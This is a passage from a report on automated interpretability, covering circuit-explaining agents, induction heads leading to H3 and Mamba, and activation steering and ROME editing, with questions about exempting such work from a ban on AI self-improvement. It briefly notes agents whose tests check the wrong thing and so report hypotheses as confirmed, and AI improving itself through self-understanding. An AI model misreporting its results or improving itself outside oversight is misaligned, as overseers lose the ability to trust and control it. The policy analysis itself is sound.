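An agent can go further than labelling and design its own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one on Claude Opus 4.1 and asked it to explain the components of six published circuits. It made about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations often matched the published ones. But it did no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of results and a single attempt.

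The published explanations were also an unreliable standard for grading Claude's answers. When the researchers asked Claude about the John-and-Mary circuit without giving it any data, it listed individual heads and their functions from memory. It did use the evidence to some extent, since its accuracy fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the experimental results. Some of the human explanations were doubtful too. One paper had described a head as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that this token received the most attention in only 42% of 150 texts.

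Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* by using 84 small models whose circuits are known in advance. A compiler turns short programs into transformers, so the programs give the correct role of each of the 163 components. Further training makes the weights look more like those of an ordinary model. The tasks include counting, sorting and matching. In one, the model outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One component marks each "x", and a later one averages the marks.

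The agent, called HyVE, receives the circuit and example inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each component, it writes code to observe the component's activity, proposes a hypothesis and designs an intervention to test it. In the "x" task, one agent swapped the first component's activity between "x" and other tokens to see whether the fractions changed as they would if the tokens themselves were swapped. If a test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, with a limit of three rounds. It then gives each component one of five role tags and a short description, and infers what the whole model does.

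The researchers checked the tags against the answer key. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the written answers, and the lower of their two scores counted. These scores agreed well with human ratings on a sample. Four models took turns at running the agent:

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
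| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task correctly identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive given that an agent could score 44% by always answering "mapper", the correct tag for 72 of the 163 components. The descriptions are a harder test, on which the best agent earned only 59% of the available marks.

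Khan and colleagues examined 17 components closely to find where the agents went wrong. The three proprietary models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often left part of the hypothesis unchecked. In one case, an agent suggested that a component detected spam by combining evidence from earlier words, then ran a test that ignored those words. Coding errors should become rarer as models get better at programming. A test that runs but checks the wrong thing is more dangerous, because the agent may then report its hypothesis as confirmed.

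When the researchers removed the testing stage, the share of tasks the agent identified fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini, from 75% to 65% with Claude and from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4. They then tried Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks with the same Claude model. It identified the task as often as HyVE but intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. An agent can therefore correctly identify a model's task without finding out how the model performs it.

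Finally, the researchers tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it. One circuit is too few to rank the models, but Gemini's result shows that a good benchmark score may not carry over to a naturally trained model.

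### What still needs a person

Software can now compute a graph, discard its weak connections, group the features and draft an explanation, but people still make most of the choices around those steps. Arora and colleagues set the number of groups by hand, and HyVE starts from a circuit that someone has already found.

People also usually choose which behaviour to explain, though Patel and colleagues have begun to automate that as well. They produced annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting each one was, and read the top ten themselves, finding two worth reporting. In one, Gemma was completing a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. The model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. Annotating 1,000 graphs by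 hand would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, while automated annotation costs about five cents a graph, or around $50 in total.

Checking whether an explanation is true is the hardest step to hand over to agents. Khan and colleagues recommend using agents as assistants for now and keeping failed or incomplete experiments visible so that a person can review them.

### What a circuit tells a designer

An engineer can use the label "Texas" to know where to look in a model. The Dallas circuit also shows that the model finds the state first and uses it to find the capital, so the second step has to happen in a later layer. If another model often failed at such questions, an engineer might find from its circuits that it recalls the state too late, with no layers left for finding the capital. The engineer could then try passing the signal through some of the layers twice, an idea they would not get from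 the label alone.

Explaining a model can be closely related to designing one. In Khan and colleagues' benchmark, a compiler turned each program into a working transformer, and the agent tried to recover what the program did. If an explanation is precise enough to write as a program, an engineer could in principle build the same mechanism into another model. At present this works only for very simple tasks, such as sorting a short list.

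Conmy and colleagues say the biggest effect of better interpretability may be more capable AI. They cite H3, an architecture inspired by induction heads, as a case where interpretability has already helped with design. Patel and colleagues also accept that interpretability research can benefit capabilities, though they expect their own work to do more good than harm. Neither project produced a better model, and the techniques behind ACDC generally make a model slower to run. But one method that Conmy and colleagues compared with ACDC began as a way to prune attention heads from a network and needed only modest changes to search for circuits, so similar code can help to explain a model or to make it smaller.

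A ban on using powerful AI for AI research would not affect ACDC, a short program with no language model in it. The exemption matters for agents like HyVE that produce explanations. An exemption for any work that leaves a model's weights unchanged would cover almost everything described here, including the swap of "Texas" for "California", which changed only Claude's activity. But it would exclude a harmless check by Haklay and colleagues. To find out whether two attention heads do the same job, they swapped the heads' weights and measured how much the output changed.

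## Induction heads and the H3 architecture

The best-documented case of a circuit helping engineers design a model began with Anthropic's March 2022 paper on induction heads, which help language models pick up patterns from a prompt. By December, a Stanford-led team had used this finding to design a new kind of layer, H3. The researchers did all the interpreting themselves rather than using AI.

### How an induction head works

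Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a kind of attention head called an induction head. It finds the token that followed an earlier appearance of the current token, and makes the model more likely to produce that token again. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

This takes two heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the token after it, so "sat" is marked as following "cat". The induction head, in a later layer, starts from the second "cat", searches for a token that follows "cat", finds "sat" and copies it to the output. An ordinary one-layer model cannot do this, because the second head needs the result of the first. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence.

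Olsson and colleagues suspected that these heads explain most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict better as it reads more of a text, without any change to its weights. People rely on this ability when they put a few examples of a task into a prompt. The researchers measured it by comparing a model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token) early and late in a passage:

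in-context learning = average loss on the 50th token − average loss on the 500th token

The difference between the model's loss on the 50th token and its loss on the 500th was below 0.15 at the start of training. It rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period.

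The models' mistakes also changed. On the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, one model became better at finishing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

The timing could have been a coincidence, so the researchers also intervened. An attention head finds tokens by their "keys", and in one experiment the researchers mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it:

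new key = s × this token's key + (1 − s) × previous token's key

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, during training. This gives a single layer information that a model normally needs two layers to get. One-layer models, which had previously lacked in-context learning, then developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. In another experiment, the researchers removed heads from trained models and found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models depended on induction heads. They did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence is mainly correlational.

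The project had a safety purpose, since in-context learning makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after a long prompt. But the experiment with the keys also changed the architecture in a way that gave a one-layer model a new ability, though the researchers made the change only to test their explanation.

### From an explanation to a new layer

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length, N². State space models are a cheaper alternative. They read the text in order and keep a summary of fixed size, called the state:

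new state = A × old state + B × current token

A and B are fixed once training ends, which allows a shortcut that processes a text of N tokens in roughly N log N steps. Going from 1,024 tokens to 8,192 multiplies N² by 64 but N log N by only about 10. However, state space models were worse than transformers at language, and it was unclear whether this was because of their design or because engineers had spent years improving transformers.

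Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, looked for the cause with two artificial tasks of the kind that Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning. In the induction head task, a model reads 30 tokens and must recall which one followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and must answer "2". Fu and colleagues trained small two-layer models on each task, including two existing kinds of state space model, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS):

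| Task | Guessing | S4D | GSS | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction head | 5.0% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25.0% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

They concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: remembering what came just after a particular token, and comparing tokens across the text. They designed H3 to have both. It computes three signals from each token, Q, K and V, and combines them:

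output = Q × store(shift(K) × V)

"Shift" delays a signal by one token, and "store" keeps a running total. Suppose one unit of the layer handles the letter "a". K and Q are 1 when the current token is "a" and 0 otherwise, while V is the value of a number and 0 for a letter. On the sequence "a 2 c 4 a", the unit works like this:

| Token | shift(K): was the last token "a"? | V | shift(K) × V | Stored total | Q: is this token "a"? | Output |
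|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The shift does the same job as the first of the two heads in a transformer, which tells each token what came before it.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether H3 could predict ordinary text, since solving short artificial puzzles would be of little use otherwise. They trained models with about 125 million weights on 50 billion tokens of web text and compared their perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

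| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| GSS | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

GSS was 3.4 points behind the transformer and H3 only 0.4, which is good evidence that the two missing abilities had been a large part of the problem. The hybrids are weaker evidence. With two attention layers, H3 beat the transformer by one point, but GSS did almost as well despite having failed the artificial tasks. The attention layers can presumably do the recalling for the whole model, so it matters much less whether the other layers can.

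The team built hybrids with up to 2.7 billion weights. The hybrids had lower perplexity than GPT-Neo transformers of similar size (5.4 against 5.7 for the largest), and one with 1.3 billion weights produced text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. Without any attention layers, H3 averaged 40.4% on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, compared with about 50% for two transformers of the same size.

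H3's speed came from its state space design, which predates the work on induction heads. Interpretability research helped that design predict text almost as well as a Transformer, which needs more compute. This is still a capability gain, because it reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance.

### Hyena, Mamba and the hybrids of 2025

Hyena followed two months after H3 and replaced attention with multiplication and long convolutions (weighted sums over the preceding tokens). *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) tested designs on tasks "inspired by mechanistic interpretability", including associative recall. The researchers used these tasks to identify three properties of attention that went along with good performance, then looked for operations that had the same properties but needed less compute.

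The tasks proved too easy, because earlier versions of associative recall had one question per sequence, whereas an ordinary page refers back to earlier names and facts many times. In December 2023 the Stanford group behind H3 reported on 17 language models that it had trained from scratch, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) found that gated convolutions, the family that includes H3 and Hyena, struggled with recall on real language. The accompanying paper, *Zoology* (2023), uses the term "mechanistic design" for the general approach of using mechanistic interpretations to design new architectures and learning algorithms.

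*Mamba* (2023) appeared the same month. Dao, who had co-led the work on H3, was one of its two authors. In the Mamba architecture, the update rule depends on the current token, so an important token can overwrite most of the state and an unimportant one can leave it almost untouched. The paper used induction heads as a test. A two-layer model trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved the task perfectly, even on sequences of 1,048,576 tokens, about 4,000 times as long. This result has limited generality because the task requires the model to remember only one token. Unlike attention, a state of fixed size cannot hold an arbitrarily long passage for copying.

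Another experiment in the same paper helps separate Mamba's contribution from H3's. The task was to copy certain tokens and ignore the filler between them. H3's structure scored 57.0% with an older state space layer and 99.7% with Mamba's selective layer. Mamba's structure scored 56.4% with the older layer and 99.8% with the selective one. Almost all the improvement on this task therefore came from the selective layer rather than the structure around it.

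The shift survived in another form in Mamba. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, which adapted an automated circuit-discovery tool to that architecture, found that short convolutions in one layer move names one position forward. This resembles both H3's shift and the first head of the pair in a transformer.

Large companies have since adopted hybrid designs. Nvidia's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0, both from 2025, combine many layers of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, with a few attention layers. Nvidia kept this combination for its Nemotron 3 models, first released in December 2025. The H3 team used a similar mixture in 2022, with two attention layers out of twelve. But the resemblance does not show how much the study of induction heads influenced the later models, and the GSS hybrid's good score suggests that much of the benefit may come from the mixture itself.

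These later models are relevant to an argument that began on an AI safety forum in 2023. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical, although its author doubted H3 would become the leading architecture. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, replied that no real advance credited to interpretability had persisted as models grew. Chan cited the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge.

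Chan was right about H3 itself, which Mamba soon overtook. But after reading the Mamba paper in March 2024, Chan noted that the architecture matched modern transformers for a given amount of training computation and was much more efficient to run. Chan and Neel Nanda had argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve the most advanced models, and Chan now considered that argument "substantially weaker". The hybrids from Nvidia and IBM weaken it further, because they show that architectures from this line can work in large commercial models.

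It is harder to settle how much credit interpretability deserves. Chan gave it little, because researchers had long tested models on toy tasks and the Mamba paper did not use the measures from the induction heads paper. *Zoology* supports the first point, tracing associative recall to research published between 1969 and 1982. H3 also drew on an earlier idea called linear attention. But Fu and colleagues took their reason for caring about recall from Olsson and colleagues, and designed the H3 layer around the failures that the tasks exposed. They probably learned from interpretability which old test mattered for language.

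Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives induction heads more credit, saying they led to better state space models, including H3 and a later one called Based. Potts also argues that interpretability can produce lasting gains despite the Bitter Lesson. For example, researchers studied how transformers represent word order and found better schemes, which helped make today's very long prompts possible. But Potts counts this work as interpretability only "in a broad sense", which includes informal analysis of how networks behave. An exemption using this definition would cover a good deal of ordinary AI development.

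### The dispute over publishing

The H3 team did not need Anthropic's cooperation, because the paper on induction heads was public. The case study's author saw the risk of advancing AI capabilities as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, but also thought publishing was extremely valuable and was unsure whether it was worth the risk.

Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023) collected views from several researchers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a large community whose members would share findings freely with each other but not with outsiders, and would promise not to use them to make AI more capable. Soares expected the danger to grow as the field improved, and predicted in a passage quoted in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* that a successful field would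 start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us".

Nanda, who co-wrote the induction heads paper, argued for openness, saying that interpretability was still too weak to do much for capabilities and that a large academic field could not grow if researchers had to hide their work. Nanda worried about direct effects on capabilities, like those of induction heads, but thought the choice of research project mattered more than the decision to publish. In Nanda's view, if publishing a finding would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else.

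Hobbhahn and Chan took a position between these two. They recommended publishing most low-risk work widely and showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first. They also warned that a small number of findings would account for most of the effect, so five harmless publications are little evidence that the sixth will be harmless. The record of interpretability before 2022 is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

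Much of the disagreement is about whether the same findings help both safety and capabilities. One commenter on the post saw little evidence that interpretability helps capabilities, and argued that because far more people work on capabilities, publishing speeds up interpretability by proportionally more. Another replied that a tool good enough to let a person rewrite a Go program's strategy by hand would also let engineers improve the program, and that interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it had also done little for safety. A different commenter, on the case study, pointed out that engineers who already have many ways to improve a model may gain little from one more, while safety researchers who have none could gain a great deal.

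A commenter on the case study proposed choosing safer subjects instead. The commenter contrasted Anthropic's exploratory research, which aimed to understand transformers in general and had inspired new architectures, with a smaller, targeted project that looked only at what models value and had produced a method for steering them. They argued that capabilities are easier to improve than safety, so general research will mostly produce ideas for improving capabilities. Others answered that targeted research can solve only the problems people already know about.

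The argument for targeted work is plausible, but it rests on very few examples and depends on being able to tell targeted work from other research in advance. Olsson and colleagues gave a specific safety reason for studying in-context learning, but it is also one of the most useful abilities a language model has. Research into what a model values, or whether it is lying, would probably have been less useful to the H3 team.

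A finding that Anthropic keeps secret from Stanford can still reach the engineers who build Anthropic's next model. Some commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post suspected that interpretability teams feel pressure to produce useful results for those engineers. Others doubted it, and neither side offered direct evidence. An exemption that relied on secrecy would have to restrict what a company's teams share with each other as well as what the company publishes.

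### What automation would change

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and removed attention heads more than 50,000 times. Software can already repeat experiments like these, and the agents that explain circuits can form and test hypotheses about what a head does. In this case, though, humans rather than agents saw that a fact about transformers suggested a test for a different architecture.

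An AI that could take that step would need few resources for the next ones. For the artificial tasks, Fu and colleagues used two-layer models and 5,000 training examples, so an agent could try many designs on very little hardware. Much of the human effort also went into the kind of trial and error that agents do well, such as the weeks Hazy Research spent adjusting its own version of the recall task. An inspector who watched only for large clusters would probably miss this work.

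The later steps would still be slow and easier to see. Each small model in the first comparison on real text was trained on 50 billion tokens, and the largest hybrid on 400 billion. These runs were necessary because H3 had scored 99.8% on associative recall, yet models in its family still had trouble recalling facts from real text. An agent that judged its designs only by small tests like associative recall would have overestimated them in the same way, but faster.

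*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* argues that explaining models to people is much safer than explaining them to AI, since an AI that understands its own workings could improve itself more easily. In the H3 case, nine months passed between the explanation and the new layer, and another year passed before Mamba. If one system could explain a model, design a new layer and test it, much of the delay between those steps might disappear, though training runs would still take time.

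An exemption could cover the discovery of induction heads but not the design of H3. If an AI had discovered induction heads, the work would have passed a purpose test. Apart from the experiment that trained models with altered keys, it would also have passed most activity tests. An AI that designed H3 would have failed both kinds of test, because its aim was a better language model. But under Ban RSI's proposal, human engineers could read the exempt AI's findings and design H3 themselves.

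An effect test would have been hard to apply in March 2022. The regulator would have had to predict that a description of two attention heads would help another team improve a rival architecture. Two years later, with H3, Hyena and Mamba all published, Chan was still unsure how much the description had contributed.

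## Steering and editing a model's internals

An activity test is easier for a regulator to apply than an effect test, because the regulator only has to look at what researchers do. The simplest version would exempt descriptive work, which reads a model's internals, and regulate interventional work, which changes them.

Much interpretability research now tries to change models as well as describe them. Huang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, object that earlier reviews treat interpretability as an observational science. Their survey covers how to find the relevant part of a model and change it to improve the model's alignment, capability or efficiency. Potts thinks the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones that can improve models directly, and that a definition of the field that leaves out improvement is too narrow. Lawmakers could still choose the narrow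 definition, which would make sense if interventions are what make models more capable and if researchers can do good descriptive work without them.

### How steering works

Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's activity while it runs:

h' = h + αd

Here h is the list of numbers that one layer produces at one token. The direction, d, is a list of the same length that stands for a concept. The strength, α, sets how much of the concept to add, or to remove if α is negative. The later layers receive h' instead of h. The weights stay the same, and the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the direction.

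A common way to find the steering vector d is to average the model's activity over texts that contain the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't. Researchers can also take d from a sparse autoencoder feature or train it directly.

Take the medical model with two neurons, where smoking activates the first, diabetes the second, and old age both. Suppose the average activity is (1.5, 1.2) for old patients and (0.5, 0.2) for young ones. The difference is (1, 1), or d = (0.71, 0.71) once scaled to length one. Suppose also that a later layer recommends surgery only if the two numbers add up to less than 2. A 72-year-old smoker produces h = (2, 1), which adds up to 3, so the model advises against surgery. With α = −1.41,

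h' = (2, 1) − 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 0)

This is the normal activity for a young smoker. It adds up to 1, and the model now recommends surgery.

If the next patient is a young smoker, the same steering turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The model loses the information that the patient smokes, and the second neuron takes a negative value, which never happens in normal use. Side effects like this recur because the formula adds the same pattern whether or not the concept is present.

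### Editing a fact with ROME

Editing lasts longer than steering because it changes the weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced an early editing method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They wanted to find where a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights stores facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" ran a model three times on each fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. The first run was normal. The second added noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. The third added the noise again but restored one internal state to its normal value, to measure how much of the answer's probability came back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single middle-layer state at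 the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the neurons' contribution there brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads.

Meng and colleagues concluded that a middle layer of neurons works like a lookup table. Activity that stands for the name (the key) goes in, and activity that stands for facts about it (the value) comes out:

value = W × key

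where W is a grid of weights. If this is right, a small change to W should change one fact and leave the others alone. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first finds the key by averaging the layer's activity over short texts that end in "Space Needle". It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing its general idea of what the Space Needle is. Finally it changes W to connect the two. If the key has length one and doesn't overlap with other keys, the update is

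new W = W + (new value − old value) × key

with the key written as a row, so that the product is a grid.

For example, let the keys for the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the values for Seattle and Paris be (1, 0) and (0, 1). At first W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it maps each landmark's key to the right city. The update adds rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), giving new rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The Space Needle's key now maps to (0, 1), which is Paris, and the Eiffel Tower's key still maps to Paris. The output for any landmark whose key overlapped with the Space Needle's would also have moved towards Paris, so the full formula corrects for overlaps found in a sample of Wikipedia text.

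The researchers tested ROME by inserting thousands of false facts, one at a time. The false answer became more likely than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the question. When they asked about similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the facts just as reliably, but the true answer for similar subjects was then more likely only 40.4% of the time.

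ROME was developed to test an explanation, not for large-scale training. It edits one fact in one direction, so a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it as Seattle's landmark. Inserting false facts doesn't make a model more capable. But Meng and colleagues point out that direct editing could save energy when correcting a model's errors, and more efficient correction is a modest capability gain.

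### Steering a base model to reason

The strongest evidence that steering can raise performance comes from *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines what further training adds when developers use it to turn a base model into a "thinking" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

The researchers first trained a very small sparse autoencoder on the thinking model's activity, averaged over each sentence of its reasoning. The autoencoder sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, the researchers trained a direction that pushes the base model towards writing what the thinking model would write.

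In the combined system, both models predict the next token. If they agree, the system uses that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder identifies the kind of step the thinking model is taking, and the system steers the base model with the direction for that kind of step. A small network sets the steering strength, and the base model still writes the text.

The main measure was the share of the thinking model's advantage that steering recovered:

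gap recovered = (steered score − base score) / (thinking score − base score)

The team tested nine pairs of models on GSM8K (school maths problems), MATH500 (harder ones) and 1,000 further questions of the MATH500 type. These are some of the MATH500 results:

| Base model | Training of the thinking model | Base | Steered | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
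| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Imitating a stronger model | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

Across the three benchmarks, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for the four pairs whose thinking model was trained only with reinforcement learning, and about 11% for the five whose thinking model was trained at least partly on worked demonstrations. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure could also mean their method finds poor directions for models trained by imitation.

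In the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the system steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, too few to spell out the answers. When the researchers replaced the steering directions with random ones of the same length in two of the pairs, the models did worse than with no steering, so the choice of direction also mattered.

The 76% is partly due to small gaps between the models and their thinking counterparts. The smallest model recovered nearly all of its gap on MATH500, but that gap was only nine points. On the harder benchmarks, the two larger models recovered between 50% and 60%. The system also didn't produce a capability that the developers lacked. It has to run the thinking model to know when to steer, so it takes more compute than the thinking model alone, and it usually scores lower.

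*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It found directions that made a reasoning model go back and reconsider its steps but did not have this effect in the base model. The results may differ from those of Venhoff and colleagues because these directions came from averaging activity, whereas Venhoff and colleagues trained theirs for the purpose.

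An AI did some of the interpreting in the 2025 study, but the steering hardly depended on it. A language model labeled the categories, and for one thinking model, 14 of the 15 labels matched ones written by people. The combined system never uses these labels when it steers. However, AI graders helped the researchers choose how many categories to use.

### Steering without a second model

Other methods don't need a thinking model running alongside. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a single direction at one layer, which recovered much of the improvement from full fine-tuning for many choices of layer. Directions trained in one model often kept some of their effect in closely related models. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) trained a direction as part of reinforcement learning on maths, then tried it on other subjects. A Qwen model with four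 billion weights solved 33.5% of a set of coding problems within eight attempts with steering, and 30.5% without it. That difference may overstate the benefit, since the model was trained with steering and removing it could handicap the model.

Steering can also reduce the compute needed to run a model, and one method for doing this uses explanations written by an AI. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) trained a natural language autoencoder on a small Qwen reasoning model and picked one solution in which the model repeatedly doubted itself. At 35 points just before a doubt, the autoencoder wrote an explanation that ended by predicting what would come next. Vitenko replaced each prediction with one in which the model continued its reasoning, converted the original and edited explanations back into activations, and averaged the differences to get a single steering direction.

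Adding this direction at paragraph breaks cut the model's accuracy on GSM8K by 0.82 percentage points and the text it generated by 45.8%. Adapted versions cut the text by 30% to 35% on harder maths questions, in models with up to 235 billion weights. On competition problems, accuracy fell by three to seven percentage points, because some doubts are useful. At one of the 35 places, the model was about to identify a mismatch between the area it had calculated, 624, and the area given in the problem, 288.

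This is a capability gain because it improves efficiency, at least on easy problems. Vitenko did not test whether the AI's explanations were necessary, and a few generic sentences written by hand might have worked just as well.

### Where a prompt works better

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with simpler ways to control a model. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models and tried to make the models work each concept into their answers to ordinary requests. One concept was the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relevance and for fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

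score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer that scores 2, 1 and 1 gets 1.2 overall. A zero on any measure makes the overall score zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every line but ignores the question gets zero.

Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, scored 0.615, and a steering method that Wu and colleagues trained themselves scored 0.543. Steering with the difference between two averages scored 0.239, and steering with sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165. With every method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant.

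Three studies from 2026 revise these findings but don't overturn them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled autoencoder features with the tags people put on their Stack Exchange posts, instead of labels written by a language model. They also tuned the steering strength for each feature. Feature steering then did about as well as LoRA on topics from several forums, but still not as well as prompting.

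Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, noticed that a prompt affects a model's activity strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas the usual steering formula uses the same strength α at every token. They trained a steering method to imitate the effect of a prompt, varying the strength from token to token. It scored 1.120 against 1.075 for prompting on the larger Gemma model, and 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller one, though the smaller model's answers also became noticeably less relevant.

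*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) then compared 23 methods, including that one, on 15 measures such as maths, general knowledge and truthfulness. No steering method expressed the concepts better than prompting without doing more damage elsewhere.

These benchmarks mostly test whether a model will bring up a topic. Prompting has an obvious advantage here, because a topic is easy to ask for and developers train models like Gemma to follow such requests. Better reasoning is harder to ask for, but Venhoff and colleagues gave the base model the same prompt with and without steering, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gain a better prompt would have achieved.

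Steering with labelled features, the kind that automated interpretability supplies, has so far been a poor way to improve a model. Jørgensen and Hansen call it "controlled damage", more useful in research than in a product. Researchers got larger gains by training directions for the purpose, a method closer to ordinary training than to reading a model's internals.

### Why description needs intervention

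Despite that record, regulating interventions could hinder safety research, because researchers intervene to find out whether their descriptions are true. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) notes that researchers use interventions both to understand models and to control them. In early studies, researchers disabled parts of a network at random to learn how networks behave in general. In later ones, they disabled chosen parts to test a particular hypothesis.

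A law that exempted only reading would have exempted GPT-4's misleading labels for GPT-2's neurons and regulated the interventions that exposed them.

The same operation can serve as a test and as an engineering method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it in their rabbit-and-mouse experiment to check an explanation, and said they were not trying to outperform existing steering methods. Six months later, Vitenko used it to shorten a model's reasoning. A regulator watching the computers would have seen an edited explanation and an added direction in both cases.

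Good labels also help an engineer choose what to steer. Wu and colleagues blamed the poor results for autoencoder features partly on shallow automatic labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results with better labels and better-chosen features. Qwen steers its own models with labelled features, and Goodfire uses internal features as training rewards. Both need to know what a feature stands for.

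However, understanding a model better doesn't always help with editing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the tracing method behind ROME did not show which layer was best to edit when replacing one fact with another. Editing could change a fact even in layers where the tracing did not locate it. A correct description may therefore be less useful to an engineer than it seems, which slightly strengthens the case for exempting descriptive work.

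Safety is a further reason to regulate some interventions, since the same tools can weaken a model's safety training, sometimes without anyone intending it.

### Whether the changed model is kept

A blurred line can still be useful if it depends on what researchers do with the model after the experiment. They could change a model as much as they liked to test an explanation, as long as they didn't keep or deploy the changed version. For example, a hospital's researchers could remove the old-age feature while the medical model read past cases, but they would need approval before a doctor used the changed model.

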